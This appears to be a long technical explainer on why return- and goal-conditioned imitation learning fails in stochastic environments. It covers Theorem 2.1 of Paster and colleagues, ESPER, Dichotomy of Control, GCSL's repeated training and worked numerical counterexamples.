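A natural fix is to take the most probable action instead of drawing one at random, but whether this works depends on how often the behaviour policy tried each option. In the gambling environment, the behaviour policy tried the options equally often, so the safe option has a probability of two thirds and the agent chooses it. Suppose instead that the behaviour policy made the small bet 60% of the time and took each of the other options 20% of the time. The weights for a return of 1 are then 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for the small bet and 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 for the safe option. The agent would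 make the small bet every time and lose 2.5 on average, which is much worse than drawing at random.

### Which outcomes an imitator can achieve reliably

Theorem 2.1 of Paster and colleagues gives a test for whether an outcome is safe to ask for. According to the theorem, an imitator achieves an outcome reliably exactly when knowing the outcome tells us nothing extra about how the environment's chance events fell. In symbols, for every recorded history and action,

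P(s′ | history, a, z) = P(s′ | history, a)

The left side is how often the state *s′* came next in trajectories labelled *z*, and the right side is how often it came next in all trajectories. "Reliably" means that an agent asked for *z* always gets *z*.

The condition is enough because of how a trajectory is produced. The agent picks an action, the environment produces a next state, and this repeats until the end. The imitator picks actions with the same probabilities as in the trajectories labelled *z*, and the environment produces next states with its usual probabilities, whatever the user asked for. If the condition holds, next states have those same probabilities in the labelled trajectories, so the imitator's runs have the same distribution as those trajectories, all of which achieved *z*. If the condition fails, the labelled trajectories may have succeeded partly through lucky transitions,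 and an imitator that copies their actions "cannot re-create the luck", as Russo puts it.

It helps to try the test on a few kinds of label.

A **final state** fails if chance helped decide it, as with the random jump. In a deterministic environment, every final state passes because there are no chance events to find out about.

A **return** label can fail in the same way. The small bet wins half the time, but every small bet labelled 1 is one that won. The safe option always returns 1, so it causes no problem under this label, but one action that sometimes succeeds by luck is enough to make a request for a return of 1 unreliable.

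The **identity of the action taken** passes the test in the gambling environment, because learning that the agent made the small bet doesn't tell us whether it won. If the labels are the names of the options and a user asks for the safe option, the formula gives that option a probability of 1. But an agent asked for the big bet takes it just as reliably, and loses 5 on average. A label that passes the test can still be a bad thing to ask for, so someone has to work out the average return for each label. ESPER, the algorithm Paster and colleagues propose, learns labels that are meant to pass the test and estimates the average return of each. In longer tasks, a list of all the actions taken may fail the test, because later actions can depend on earlier luck.

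### Three qualifications to the theorem

Yang, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *Dichotomy of Control*, found an error in the original theorem by Paster and colleagues, which let the imitator see only the current state and the label. In the counterexample, the environment is deterministic. An agent makes two choices, each 0 or 1, and the first choice has no effect on the state in which it makes the second. The label records whether the two choices matched. Half of the matching runs are 0, 0 and half are 1, 1, so an imitator asked for a match picks 0 or 1 with equal probability each time, and half its runs don't match. It would succeed if it could remember its first choice, which is why the condition above refers to the history. Paster and colleagues have since added a correction. Returns raise the same problem because the agent has to know how much it has already collected. Decision Transformer's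 running target supplies that information.

The condition above covers only next states, so random rewards need a separate condition. Suppose every run of the gambling environment ended in the same final state, with the payoff recorded only as a reward. Then no label could give any information about the next state, and a return of 1 would meet the condition even though it was partly luck. Yang and colleagues therefore also require that the label give no extra information about the reward. Including the payoff in the state would have the same effect.

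The word "exactly" is also too strong for tasks with more than one decision. Suppose a robot crossing an icy yard slips into a ditch half the time, and the behaviour policy climbs out in half of those cases and gives up in the rest. In 100 runs, 50 cross without slipping, 25 slip and climb out, and 25 fail. Only a third of the successful runs include a slip, compared with half of all runs, so success is correlated with luck and fails the test. Yet an imitator asked for success will always succeed, because in every successful example that reached the ditch, the robot climbed out. An outcome that passes the test is safe to ask for, but one that fails may also be safe if later actions can make up for bad luck. With a single decision, as in the gambling environment, there is no chance to recover, and the theorem holds in both directions.

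### Luck, impossible requests and hidden information

An imitator can fall short of a request for several reasons, and they call for different remedies.

A policy may miss the requested outcome because no policy can guarantee it. Brandfonbrener and colleagues give an example with only one action, which pays 1 with a small probability and 0 otherwise. If that probability is 1%, a user who asks for 1 will get 0.01 on average, even though the agent had no other action to choose. A gap between the request and the result therefore doesn't by itself show that a policy is poor.

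The agent loses reward once a better action is available. In their next example, a second action always gives a reward of 0.99, and the behaviour policy takes each action half the time. The second action never gives 1, so an agent asked for 1 always takes the risky action and gets 0.01 on average. Yang and colleagues use a similar case, in which one action has a 1% chance of giving 100 and the alternative is a certain 10. Both problems disappear if the user asks for 0.99 or 10 instead, but the user then has to know which returns are realistic, and the highest return in the dataset is a poor guide.

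Luck can also do damage that no choice of request will repair. In the gambling environment, the request for 1 was perfectly realistic and the agent still lost money. Brandfonbrener and colleagues go further with an example in which all returns are 0 or 1. With their small probability set to 10%, it looks like this:

| Action | Chance of a return of 1 | How often the behaviour policy took it | Weight when asked for 1 |
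|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 90% | 10% | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 |
| Bad | 10% | 90% | 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09 |

The good action is nine times as likely to succeed, but the behaviour policy took it a ninth as often, so the two weights are equal. The agent therefore picks each action half the time and earns 0.5 on average, well above the behaviour policy's 0.18 but far below the 0.9 it could have earned. Requesting 0, the only other option, makes the agent take the bad action almost every time. Yang and colleagues trained agents on 1,000 samples from this problem, varying the small probability from 10% to 50%. The return-conditioned agent chose the two actions equally often in every case. Their own method, which tries to remove luck from the labels, came close to the best possible result.

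Hidden information that influenced the recorded actions makes the data misleading even before relabelling. *Counterfactual Rollouts for Offline Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Bo and Zhang, 2026) describes a corridor beside a pool of lava. When the wind is unfavourable, stepping forward puts the agent in the lava. The expert who recorded the data could feel the wind, so it stepped forward when the wind was favourable and paused otherwise. The learner cannot observe the wind, and in its data stepping forward is almost always safe.

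Suppose the corridor is one step long, the wind is favourable half the time at each time step, and the expert always gets through. Every recorded visit leads to the goal, so the formula's reweighting by the label "goal" changes nothing. The learner copies the expert's frequencies, stepping forward half the time and pausing otherwise. But unlike the expert's steps, the learner's don't depend on the wind, so half of them end in lava and it reaches the goal only half the time.

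The test in Theorem 2.1 would not have detected this. In the data, a forward step from the corridor always leads to safety, with or without the label, so the two sides of the condition match. The theorem assumes that the recorded frequencies are those of the environment, as Yang and colleagues state explicitly in their version, but here they are the frequencies for an agent that can feel the wind.

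More data of the same kind would not help either. The recordings show what happened when the expert stepped forward, which in this example was half the time, but not what would have happened if it had stepped forward when it paused. Given only these recordings, stepping forward regardless of the wind might be safe anywhere from 50% to 100% of the time. Huang and colleagues deal with this by training on pessimistic guesses about the missing cases, learned partly from recordings of failures. In their tests on goal-reaching tasks, this correction substantially raised the success rate of a method that learns values by contrasting the states that followed an action with unrelated states. Without it, that method also overrated stepping forward.

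Hidden information can also mislead an agent about its own past actions. Suppose the wind stays the same for a whole episode and the corridor is several steps long. An agent trained to predict the expert's next action from the history learns that a forward step indicates favourable wind. If it then steps forward by chance and survives, perhaps because the first stretch is sheltered, it will treat its own step as evidence about the wind and continue with too much confidence. *Shaking the foundations* (2021) calls such mistakes "delusions" and traces them to hidden factors that affect both actions and observations. It proposes treating the agent's own actions as interventions, so that the agent learns about its task only from their effects.

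None of this applies if the expert lacked the information too. The order of a shuffled pack of cards that nobody has seen is ordinary chance, so the recorded frequencies are correct for any player. The corridor problem also disappears when the learner collects its own data, because an agent that cannot feel the wind cannot time its steps by it.

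## Repeating the training: why later rounds need not improve the policy

An agent that collects its own data can train in rounds, using the attempts it makes after each round of imitation as data for the next. GCSL and upside-down RL both do this, in the hope that small improvements will add up to a policy close to the best one. In a stochastic environment, the policy can instead stop improving well short of the best one or get worse from round to round.

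### The loop

In each round of GCSL, the agent draws a goal and pursues it with its current policy for a fixed number of steps, *T*. It relabels the trajectory, adds the resulting examples to its dataset, and trains on everything collected so far. In Ghosh and colleagues' experiments, each episode lasted 50 steps. The agent acted at random for the first 10,000 steps and then always took its policy's most probable action.

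Repetition helped in those experiments. The agent learned much more slowly when Ghosh and colleagues collected all the data with random actions, and also more slowly when it kept only the latest 10,000 transitions. A likely reason is that random actions seldom lead far from the start, so a better policy collects examples of goals that the agent would otherwise rarely reach.

Upside-down RL selects its data more strictly. Srivastava and colleagues keep only the episodes with the highest returns so far and base the agent's next commands on the best of them. They acknowledge that the method does not formally maximise expected return. The push towards higher returns comes from the choice of episodes.

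In the gambling environment from the previous section, this choice leads to the worst option. Once the buffer holds enough winning big bets, the agent commands itself to get 5 and makes the big bet every time. Only the wins enter the buffer, so further rounds do not correct the mistake.

*On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning* (Štrupl, Szehr and colleagues, 2025) describes how keeping the best episodes can hurt when high returns are unlikely even with the best play, moderate returns are easy to get, and attempts at a high return often end badly. It can also help, for example when every return is 0 or 1. The buffer then eventually contains only episodes in which the agent asked for 1 and got it, so the training has a single fixed criterion, for which it converges.

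### A lower bound on success

Ghosh and colleagues proved that GCSL's training raises a lower bound on the agent's success. Let J(π) be the chance that the agent is at its commanded goal when the episode ends. Let L(π) be the training objective, which is the sum of log π(a | s, z) over a trajectory, averaged over the recorded trajectories, with the final state as the label *z*. If a single earlier policy collected the data, then

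J(π) ≥ L(π) − 4T(T − 1)d² + C

Here *d* is the distance between the new policy and the earlier one, measured as the largest difference in the probability they assign to any set of actions, over all states, goals and numbers of steps left. *C* is a constant that does not depend on the new policy.

The proof starts with the trajectories that reached their commanded goals. Making the actions in these trajectories more probable tends to raise J, and an existing theorem about policy updates bounds the error by a term that grows with *d*. GCSL also relabels the trajectories that missed their goals and trains on them. Each of these trajectories adds the logarithm of a probability, which is never positive, so including them can only lower the total. The result is still a lower bound, but it may be much further below the true value.

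Ghosh and colleagues show that the slack from relabelling disappears if the agent never misses its goal, or if the trajectories that miss have the same distribution as those that hit. Neither condition is likely to hold early in training.

Raising a lower bound on J does not necessarily raise J. If J is 0.6 and the bound rises from 0.1 to 0.3, J can still fall to 0.5. The theorem does not ensure that the bound equals J for the policy that starts the round. If the two were equal, any rise in the bound would lift it above the old value of J, so the policy would be certain to improve.

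The distance term further weakens the bound. For episodes of 50 steps, 4T(T − 1) is 9,800, so a shift of one percentage point in the probability of an action lowers the bound by 0.98, which is almost the whole range of J (0 to 1). Štrupl and colleagues (2025) add that *d* shrinks to 0 only if successive policies converge, which is hard to prove. Even if they converge, the bound does not imply that they converge to the best policy.

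A second theorem by Ghosh and colleagues guarantees good performance, but only in deterministic environments. Suppose the data include every action with some probability, and the trained policy is within a distance ε of a perfect imitator's policy in every situation. The probability that the two policies choose differently at least once in *T* steps is then at most ε*T*. If they always choose the same actions, they follow the same path, because the environment is deterministic. The agent's success rate is therefore less than ε*T* below the best possible, or 5 percentage points for ε = 0.001 and 50 steps. One round of training is enough if the data cover everything, so in a deterministic environment later rounds matter mainly for coverage.

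### Averaging, then reweighting

The previous section showed that after one round, the imitator is guaranteed to do at least as well at a requested outcome as a behaviour policy that ignores the request. From the second round on, this is the wrong comparison, because the agent that collected the data was no longer ignoring its goal. Eysenbach and colleagues call this comparison "apples-to-oranges". A later round improves the policy only if the new policy beats the old one when both know the goal.

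To answer it, they split each round into two parts. The first is the averaging step. Relabelling discards the original goal, so the training data for a state pool all the actions the agent took there, whatever it was trying to do:

β(a | s) = Σ β(a | s, g) × p(g | s)

The sum is over the commanded goals *g*, and p(g | s) is the share of visits to *s* in which the agent was pursuing *g*. The second part is the Bayes formula from the previous section, which reweights the pooled actions by their Q-values for the new label.

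Reweighting improves the pooled policy, since actions with above-average Q-values gain probability and the others lose it. But pooling may already have made the policy worse by more than reweighting can improve it. Suppose an agent always turns left for one goal and right for another. Pooling gives it an even chance of turning left or right for either goal. If turning right can never reach the left-hand goal, its Q-value for that goal is 0 and reweighting restores the original policy. If turning right sometimes reaches that goal by luck, the reweighted policy will still sometimes turn right for it.

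### An example with two states

*Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets* (Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues, 2022) gives an example that can be worked out by hand. In each episode, the agent is told to reach state A or state B, with equal probability, and makes one choice between two actions. One action is matched to A and the other to B. Each action leads to its matching state with probability *p*, which is at least one half, and to the other state with probability 1 − *p*. The best policy always takes the action that matches the goal, and it succeeds with probability *p*.

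Suppose the agent starts with this best policy. Since each goal comes up half the time, so does each action, and the pooled policy takes either action with probability one half. For goal A, action A has a Q-value of *p* and action B has a Q-value of 1 − *p*. Reweighting an even split by these values gives action A a probability of exactly *p*. The agent now succeeds if it picks the right action and it works, or if it picks the wrong action and that misfires:

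p × p + (1 − p) × (1 − p) = p² + (1 − p)²

In the next round, the agent picks the right action with probability *p* for both goals. The pooled policy is again an even split, so training returns the same policy in this round and every later one. Keeping the data from earlier rounds does not help, because those data are evenly split too.

At *p* = 0.6, the agent's success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.36 + 0.16 = 0.52. Štrupl and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation with 10,000 trajectories per round. They also started an agent with random choices, and its success rate rose slightly, from 0.50 to the same 0.52.

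The loss compared with the best policy is

p − p² − (1 − p)² = p(1 − p) − (1 − p)² = (1 − p)(2p − 1)

| *p* | Best success rate | After one or more rounds | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0 |
| 0.60 | 0.600 | 0.520 | 0.080 |
| 0.75 | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| 0.90 | 0.900 | 0.820 | 0.080 |
| 0.99 | 0.990 | 0.980 | 0.010 |
| 1.00 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0 |

The loss is 0 at both ends of the table, but for different reasons. At *p* = 1 the environment is deterministic, and reweighting removes the wrong action altogether. At *p* = 0.5 the actions make no difference, so no policy can do better or worse than 0.5. The loss is largest at *p* = 0.75. Close to *p* = 1, it is about 1 − *p*, so an environment in which actions misfire 1% of the time costs the agent about one percentage point. (The stability theory in the 2025 paper extends this kind of result to more complicated environments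 that are almost deterministic.)

A small loss near *p* = 0.5 can be misleading, because even the best policy beats random choice by only *p* − 0.5. The trained agent beats it by 2(*p* − 0.5)², which is a fraction 2*p* − 1 of the possible advantage. At *p* = 0.6 this is a fifth, or 0.02 out of 0.10.

The example also shows how loose the lower bound can be. The best policy gives probability 0 to action B when the goal is A. But at *p* = 0.6, two fifths of its trajectories end at the state that doesn't match the action, and relabelling turns each one into an example of the wrong action for its new goal. Because the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity, L is minus infinity for the best policy. One round of training raises L to about −0.67 while the success rate falls from 0.60 to 0.52. Ghosh and colleagues describe their bound as exact for the optimal policy, which cannot be true here.

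Štrupl and colleagues generalise the example in a lemma. If two goals have no best action in common in some state one step before the end, and every action there has some chance of reaching each goal, then the policies produced by repeated training cannot approach the optimum.

The two sets of best actions don't overlap, so the pooled policy must give at least one of them a probability of one half or less. For that set's goal, reweighting can multiply the odds of a best action by at most the ratio of the highest Q-value to the lowest. With *p* = 0.6 this ratio is 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, so odds of 1 to 1 become at most 1.5 to 1, which is a probability of 0.6. The probability can get close to 1 only if the wrong actions almost never succeed. The lemma covers only the last step, though Štrupl and colleagues expect that similar counterexamples exist for longer tasks. It also does not apply if some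 action can never reach one of the goals.

### When each round is worse than the last

In the two-state example, all the damage happens in the first round. Eysenbach and colleagues show that it can also continue. They begin with a single decision in which the agent picks a point on a line and two equally common tasks reward the points differently. One round of pooling and reweighting leaves the agent with returns about 13% lower than those of the policies it started with. They then state three negative results:

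- **Proposition 3.3:** the trained policy can fail to be optimal.
- **Proposition 3.4:** it can be worse than the goal-conditioned policy that collected the data.
- **Proposition 3.5:** repeated training can lower performance on a task in every round.

Each proposition establishes only that such a case exists, not how common the problem is. As with a single round, more data or a larger network would not prevent the problem.

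A modified two-state example illustrates the third proposition. The agent still starts from the best policy with *p* = 0.6, but goal A comes up nine times as often as goal B, so the pooled policy takes action A 90% of the time. For goal B, the weights are 0.9 × 0.4 = 0.36 for action A and 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 for action B, so the agent takes the wrong action 86% of the time.

| Round | Success rate, goal A | Success rate, goal B |
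|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.600 | 0.600 |
| 1 | 0.586 | 0.429 |
| 2 | 0.590 | 0.422 |
| 3 | 0.592 | 0.417 |
| Limit | 0.600 | 0.400 |

The more often the agent takes action A, the more the pooled data favour that action, until the agent takes it regardless of its goal. The agent then reaches goal B less often than one that chooses at random. Its overall success rate is still 0.58, which hides this failure because goal B is rare.

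Ghosh and colleagues' agents take the most probable action. This would solve the original example, because the right action always has the higher probability when the goals are equally common and *p* is above one half. In the uneven version it makes the policy perform worse, because the most probable action for goal B is the wrong one and the agent would take it every time.

Eysenbach and colleagues observed the same pattern in a navigation task with two goals, where the agent pursued one goal nine times as often as the other. They calculated each update exactly, so there was no sampling error. The agent learned a nearly optimal route to the common goal but not to the rare one.

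Repeated training can make the agent worse at some tasks even when all tasks are equally common. Another example from the same paper shows this with three actions and three tasks. Only the first action solves the first task, so training makes the agent always take it there. The third action solves the third task 40% of the time, and the first action solves it 30% of the time. Pooling keeps adding first actions from the first task to the data for the third, and they succeed often enough that reweighting does not remove them. With repeated training, the agent became optimal on the first task but worse than it started on the other two.

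Performance can also rise before it falls. In their 2025 paper, Štrupl and colleagues study three states arranged in a ring, with one action that usually keeps the agent where it is and another that usually moves it to the next state. The agent has up to eight steps to reach its goal. In one setting they plot, the success rate swings up and down in the early rounds, peaks after the second or third, and then declines, so training for longer makes the policy worse.

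### Where averaging does no harm

The averaging step matters more when different goals require different actions in the same states. If the goals require similar actions, pooling is useful because it gives the policy more examples to learn from for each goal. If the agent visits different states for different goals, little gets mixed, because almost all visits to a given state come from the same goal. For example, a robot that turns left at the front door for the kitchen and right for the garage has a conflict at the door, but not in the kitchen.

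Harm is therefore most likely when the agent passes through the same states on the way to different goals but must act differently there for each goal. Eysenbach and colleagues expect this to happen more often when starting positions vary widely, the range of goals is wide, and the environment is stochastic. The worst case is a task with a single decision, because all goals then share the only state.

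Repeating the training can do harm even when the environment involves no luck. Reweighting undoes the averaging completely only if the wrong actions have a Q-value of 0. In a deterministic environment, they do if the labels include the number of steps left. Without the step count, the policy still gives detours some probability. Ghosh and colleagues left the count out of the policy in their main experiments and found that GCSL still worked well and that the agents took fairly direct routes on the tasks examined. Adding the count sped up learning on a simulated moon landing but hurt performance on a task in which a robot arm pushes a block, where the agent explored less effectively.

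The next averaging step includes the policy for every commanded goal, so Eysenbach and colleagues advise choosing goals whose averaged policy is a good starting point for the tasks that matter. If only one outcome matters, the agent can avoid averaging across goals by commanding that outcome every time.

A related choice is whether to count every trajectory as a success at something. Eysenbach and colleagues tested this on a line of squares, where the agent had to learn to move far to the left or far to the right. In one version, every square to the left or right of the start counted as a success for that direction. In the other, only the outermost squares counted, and the agent discarded the rest of the data. Discarding data hurt when there was little of it, because too few examples were left, but helped when there was plenty, because the examples it kept were better.

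### Undoing the averaging

Eysenbach and colleagues propose a correction that removes the averaging step. The agent trains two policies on the same data. One is the usual imitator π(a | s, z). The other, π_N(a | s), predicts the action from the state alone, so it learns the pooled policy. The Bayes formula implies that the ratio of the two is proportional to the Q-value. The new policy applies this ratio to the old goal-conditioned policy instead of the pooled one:

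new π(a | s, g) ∝ β(a | s, g) × π(a | s, g) / π_N(a | s)

To act, the agent draws several candidate actions from its old policy for the goal and picks one with probability proportional to the ratio. It doesn't need to train a separate network for Q-values.

In the two-state example with *p* = 0.6, the ratio is 1.5 to 1 in favour of the right action. An agent that starts with random choices multiplies its odds of choosing the right action by 1.5 in every round, so the probability of that action rises from 0.5 to 0.6, 0.69 and 0.77 in the first three rounds and to 0.98 after ten. Its success rate is then 0.597, close to the best possible 0.60. An agent that starts with the best policy keeps it. The figures are the same if goal A is nine times as common as goal B, because dividing by the pooled policy cancels the difference in frequency.

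Tasks with several decisions add another problem. The ratio gives an action's Q-value for an agent that follows the pooled policy afterwards, but the actual agent will keep pursuing its goal. An action may look poor only because the agent usually pursued other goals after taking it. To prove convergence, Eysenbach and colleagues therefore add a filter that keeps a relabelled trajectory only if its probability under the policy for the new goal is between 1 − ε and 1 + ε times its probability under the policy for the original goal.

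With this filter, the method converges to within 2γε / (1 − γ)² of the best possible return. The proof assumes finitely many states, actions and tasks, and perfect learning in every round. For γ = 0.98, this bound is 4,900 × ε. Returns lie between 0 and 1, so the guarantee is informative only if ε is below about 0.0002, and a filter that strict would discard nearly every trajectory whose original goal called for different behaviour.

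Eysenbach and colleagues did not use the filter in their main experiments, so the guarantee does not cover those results. In a separate test on one navigation task, adding the filter did not hurt performance. Without the filter, the corrected method learned nearly optimal routes to both goals in the navigation task with a common and a rare goal, and it found the optimal policies for all three tasks in the three-action example.

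They also compared it with GCSL on the tasks from Ghosh and colleagues' paper, with five training runs for each setting:

| Version of the tasks | Median improvement over GCSL |
|---|---|
| Original | 3% |
| Biased actions | 149% |
| Biased goals | 62% |

The biased-action experiment used a fixed dataset collected by a trained GCSL agent that took its preferred action only 5% of the time and a random other action otherwise. In the biased-goal experiment, the agents collected their own data, and the goals were restricted in both training and testing. For example, a robot was asked to open a door only to angles in one half of the usual range.

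The agents in the test with the largest improvement never collected new data, so that result is weak evidence about repeated training. It shows that a lopsided behaviour policy does a lot of damage even in one round. The 3% improvement on the original tasks suggests that averaging hardly matters there, which fits Ghosh and colleagues' finding that GCSL performs well on them. Eysenbach and colleagues suspect that these benchmarks are "accidentally easy" because their actions and goals are spread almost evenly, which may not be true of real problems.

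A simpler way to avoid averaging is to train only on trajectories that reached the goal the agent was pursuing. Štrupl and colleagues (2025) show that the update then multiplies the old policy for each goal by that policy's own Q-values, a procedure known to converge to an optimal policy even in stochastic environments. However, the agent learns from far fewer examples. This method also gives up relabelling, which made the larger bit-flipping tasks solvable by letting the agent learn from failures.

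## Labelling trajectories with what the agent can control

Another way to fix outcome-conditioned imitation is to keep the relabelling but change the label so that it reflects only the agent's actions, not randomness in the environment. The agent could then be conditioned on a good label and copy the behaviour that led to it, and training would still be ordinary supervised learning.

### Expected returns as commands

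Schmidhuber's 2019 proposal for upside-down RL already contains a simple version of this. The agent keeps a running average of the reward that followed each action in each state. When it relabels a trajectory, it adds up these averages instead of the rewards it received. In the gambling environment, every small bet then gets the label −2.5, whether it won or lost. Only the safe option gets the label 1, so an agent asked for 1 takes the safe option every time.

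This works because only the reward is random. Suppose instead that the small bet leads at random to one of two rooms, and that the agent collects 1 in the first room and loses 6 in the second. The reward in each room is certain, so the average there equals what the agent received, and the winning bets are again labelled 1. For random next states, Schmidhuber suggests dynamic programming, which computes values backwards from later states to earlier ones, as in the Bellman equation. He concedes that this "essentially adopts central aspects" of the traditional methods that upside-down RL was meant to replace.

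He also suggests giving the network the current time step as an input, so that it can learn when each reward occurred. This would account for past wins, but if the bets are truly random, knowing when those wins occurred doesn't help predict the next one.

### ESPER: clusters that hide the luck

ESPER, the algorithm from Paster and colleagues, learns its labels from the data in three phases.

In the first phase, a recurrent network reads each trajectory and assigns it to a cluster. A second network predicts the agent's actions from the state and the cluster, and a third predicts the next state from the history, the action and the cluster. The clustering network learns to minimise

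−β₁ log p(a | s, cluster) + β₂ log p(s′ | history, a, cluster)

where β₁ and β₂ set the balance between the two terms. The first term falls when the cluster makes actions easier to predict. The second falls when the cluster makes next states harder to predict. Between these updates, the third network trains to predict next states as well as it can. If the clusters contain information about luck, its predictions improve, and the clustering network can lower its own loss by removing that information. One big cluster would hide all the luck, but it would say nothing about the agent's actions, so the first term discourages it.

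In the second phase, another network learns the average return of each cluster. In the third, a policy learns to predict the recorded actions from the state and that average.

In the gambling environment, the natural clusters are the three options. The 100 small bets share one cluster with an average return of −2.5, so an agent asked for a return of 1 always takes the safe option. Clustering also works in the version with two rooms, because a cluster that revealed which room came next would raise the second term.

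Adversarial training may still leave some luck in the clusters. Suppose one cluster holds all 50 winning big bets and only 10 of the losing ones. Its average return is (50 × 5 − 10 × 15) / 60 ≈ 1.67, above the safe option's 1. An agent asked for the highest available label would make the big bet and lose 5 on average. This happens whenever wins make up more than 80% of a cluster of big bets. Paster and colleagues saw this effect when they trained several agents on this task with different settings. Agents performed worse if their clusters helped to predict the next state.

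They built two larger tasks to test the method. In Connect Four, the opponent plays perfectly, except that it fails to place a piece in the rightmost column 20% of the time. The agent can win by playing well, or it can stack four pieces in that column and rely on the opponent not blocking them. Half the data come from a player that always tries to stack. The other task is a short version of the sliding puzzle 2048, in which new tiles appear at random and the agent gets a reward of 1 for making a 128 tile. The comparison includes conservative Q-learning (CQL), a method for fixed datasets that keeps its value estimates low. The best possible average return is 1 on every task.

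| Task | Decision Transformer | CQL | ESPER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gambling | −0.02 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Connect Four | 0.80 | 0.61 | 0.99 |
| 2048 | 0.57 | 0.70 | 0.81 |

These are the best results over different target returns, averaged over three seeds. Decision Transformer's −0.02 is compatible with the −0.17 calculated earlier, since its standard deviation was 0.24. The 0.80 for Connect Four is harder to believe, because the same paper's text gives the return-conditioned agent a score of 0.2 or less on this task, and a version with a simple feedforward network scored 0.24. ESPER scores higher even if the 0.80 is correct.

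ESPER also responded better than Decision Transformer to the returns requested of it. In 2048, changing the target moved ESPER's win rate between 30% and 80%. Training on all 5 million steps of data instead of 5% brought ESPER's returns closer to the targets, but not Decision Transformer's. On nine deterministic walking tasks, where luck plays no part, the two methods averaged about 64 and 63 on a scale where 100 is expert performance. These results are encouraging, but the evidence on luck comes from three tasks that Paster and colleagues designed to expose the problem.

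ESPER needs a reasonably accurate model of the environment, since a poor predictor of next states cannot detect a leak. Paster and colleagues also warn that adversarial training is sensitive to its settings and that different runs may find different clusters. ESPER ignores luck in rewards unless the state records it. Yang and colleagues object that it gives the same label to two very different behaviours if their average return is the same. Mixing these behaviours need not lower the average return if the policy sees the full history, but it can cause errors in a network that outputs a single number. In Schmidhuber's example, an agent has passed an obstacle equally often on the left and on the right. A network trained to minimise squared error steers halfway between the two and hits the obstacle.

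The targets an agent uses at test time may also not match its training labels, as Wang, Yang and colleagues (2023) point out in *Critic-Guided Decision Transformer for Offline Reinforcement Learning*. Suppose a game has two rounds, each of which pays 0 or 2 with equal probability for good play and always 0 for bad play. Good play over both rounds has an expected return of 2, so the agent starts with that as its target. If the first round pays 2, Decision Transformer subtracts that reward from the target, leaving 0. The agent would then imitate bad play, which is labelled 0, because good play in the second round is labelled 1.

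### Dichotomy of Control

Yang and colleagues' own method, Dichotomy of Control, turns the absence of luck into an explicit constraint. A network summarises the next 20 steps of a trajectory as a label *z*, which is a list of numbers. The policy learns to predict actions from *z*, subject to two conditions at every step:

MI(r ; z | history, a) = 0

MI(s′ ; z | history, a) = 0

MI is mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. It is 0 exactly when the two are independent, so the label must pass the test from Theorem 2.1 for rewards as well as next states. The label may still describe the agent's later actions.

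Earlier methods restricted all the information that a label contained about the future. Yang and colleagues call this a "lose-lose" trade-off because a strict limit also removes information about actions, so the agent cannot tell one behaviour from another, while a loose limit leaves in information about luck. Their algorithm trains an extra network to distinguish the actual reward and next state from ones drawn at random from the dataset. It penalises the label *z* to the extent that *z* helps the network make this distinction.

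The algorithm draws many labels that are plausible for the starting state, estimates the average return V(z) of each, and acts on the label with the highest estimate, so the user does not have to request a return. Yang and colleagues prove that, for any label that occurs in the data, V(z) equals the average return the agent will actually get, a property they call consistency. The proof extends the reasoning behind Theorem 2.1 to random rewards. It requires that the two conditions hold exactly, that learning is perfect, and that the recorded frequencies match the environment's, which they do not in the lava corridor.

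A second theorem covers a policy that sees only the current state and the label, in environments where rewards and next states depend only on the current state and action. It holds despite the counterexample with two matching choices, because the average return in these environments depends only on how often the agent takes each action in each state at each step, and the policy reproduces those frequencies.

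Consistency does not imply good performance. If every trajectory had the same label, both conditions would hold and V(z) would be correct, but the agent would merely copy the behaviour policy. The guarantee is useful only if the data contain good behaviour and the labels separate it from the rest.

In the experiments, Dichotomy of Control helped most when the data were poor. Yang and colleagues tested it on FrozenLake, a grid of ice on which the agent sometimes slips sideways. For each setting, they collected 100 trajectories from a trained agent, replacing some of its actions with random ones. With 30% random actions, Decision Transformer did about as well as Dichotomy of Control. With 50%, Dichotomy of Control did better at every level of slipperiness. With 70%, it still learned reasonable policies, while Decision Transformer was hardly better than copying all the data. The method probably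 helps less when a skilled agent collects the data because most successes then involve good actions, so copying them does little harm.

They also added noise to the actions of several simulated robots. Dichotomy of Control generally beat Decision Transformer over five seeds. It also beat a method that restricts all information about the future, most clearly on harder robots such as the humanoid. The comparison was fair to that method, because its results used the best of three penalty settings, while Dichotomy of Control used the same setting throughout.

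### Why long tasks are harder

A label for a whole trajectory cannot include actions that reveal whether the agent was lucky. The robot in the icy yard slips into a ditch half the time, and its label cannot include "climbs out" because only a robot that has slipped can climb out. The label would have to describe a rule, such as climbing out if it slips, but we can't tell from the 50 runs without a slip which rule the robot was following.

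Dividing those 50 runs at random can still produce clusters that meet the conditions. Half go with the 25 runs in which the robot climbed out, and half with the 25 in which it gave up. Half the runs in each cluster then include a slip, as the conditions require, and the average success rates are 100% and 50%, which are the correct values of the two rules.

This gets much harder as a task gets longer. With ten possible accidents and two ways to respond to each, there are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 rules, and a run shows only the responses to the accidents that happened. A method with limited data will have to pool many of these rules, which averages good responses with bad ones, or else use labels that partly reflect luck.

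### Labels from learned values

A value function can evaluate one action at a time, so it doesn't have to identify a rule for the whole task. *ACT* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2023) labels each action with its advantage, Q(s, a) − V(s), which is the action's expected return minus the average for that state. In the gambling environment, the behaviour policy averages −2.17, so all the small bets have an advantage of −0.33 and the safe option has 3.17. At test time, another network predicts the highest advantage available in each state, and the agent uses that as its target. Nobody has to choose a return, and the agent doesn't keep a running total that could diverge from the labels.

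Gao and colleagues note that Q-values are hard to learn when rewards are sparse, so they also offer an advantage estimate that relies partly on observed rewards, to a degree set by λ. At λ = 1, the estimate is the observed return minus V(s), so a winning small bet gets 1 + 2.17 = 3.17, the same as the safe option.

They can also learn a V that is too high. To approximate the value of the best recorded actions, they can push V(s) towards the higher values of r + γV(s′), but those values may be high because of a lucky transition rather than a good action. If they push V far enough, the learned value of entering the casino would be 5, the big bet's prize, although the best policy there earns 1.

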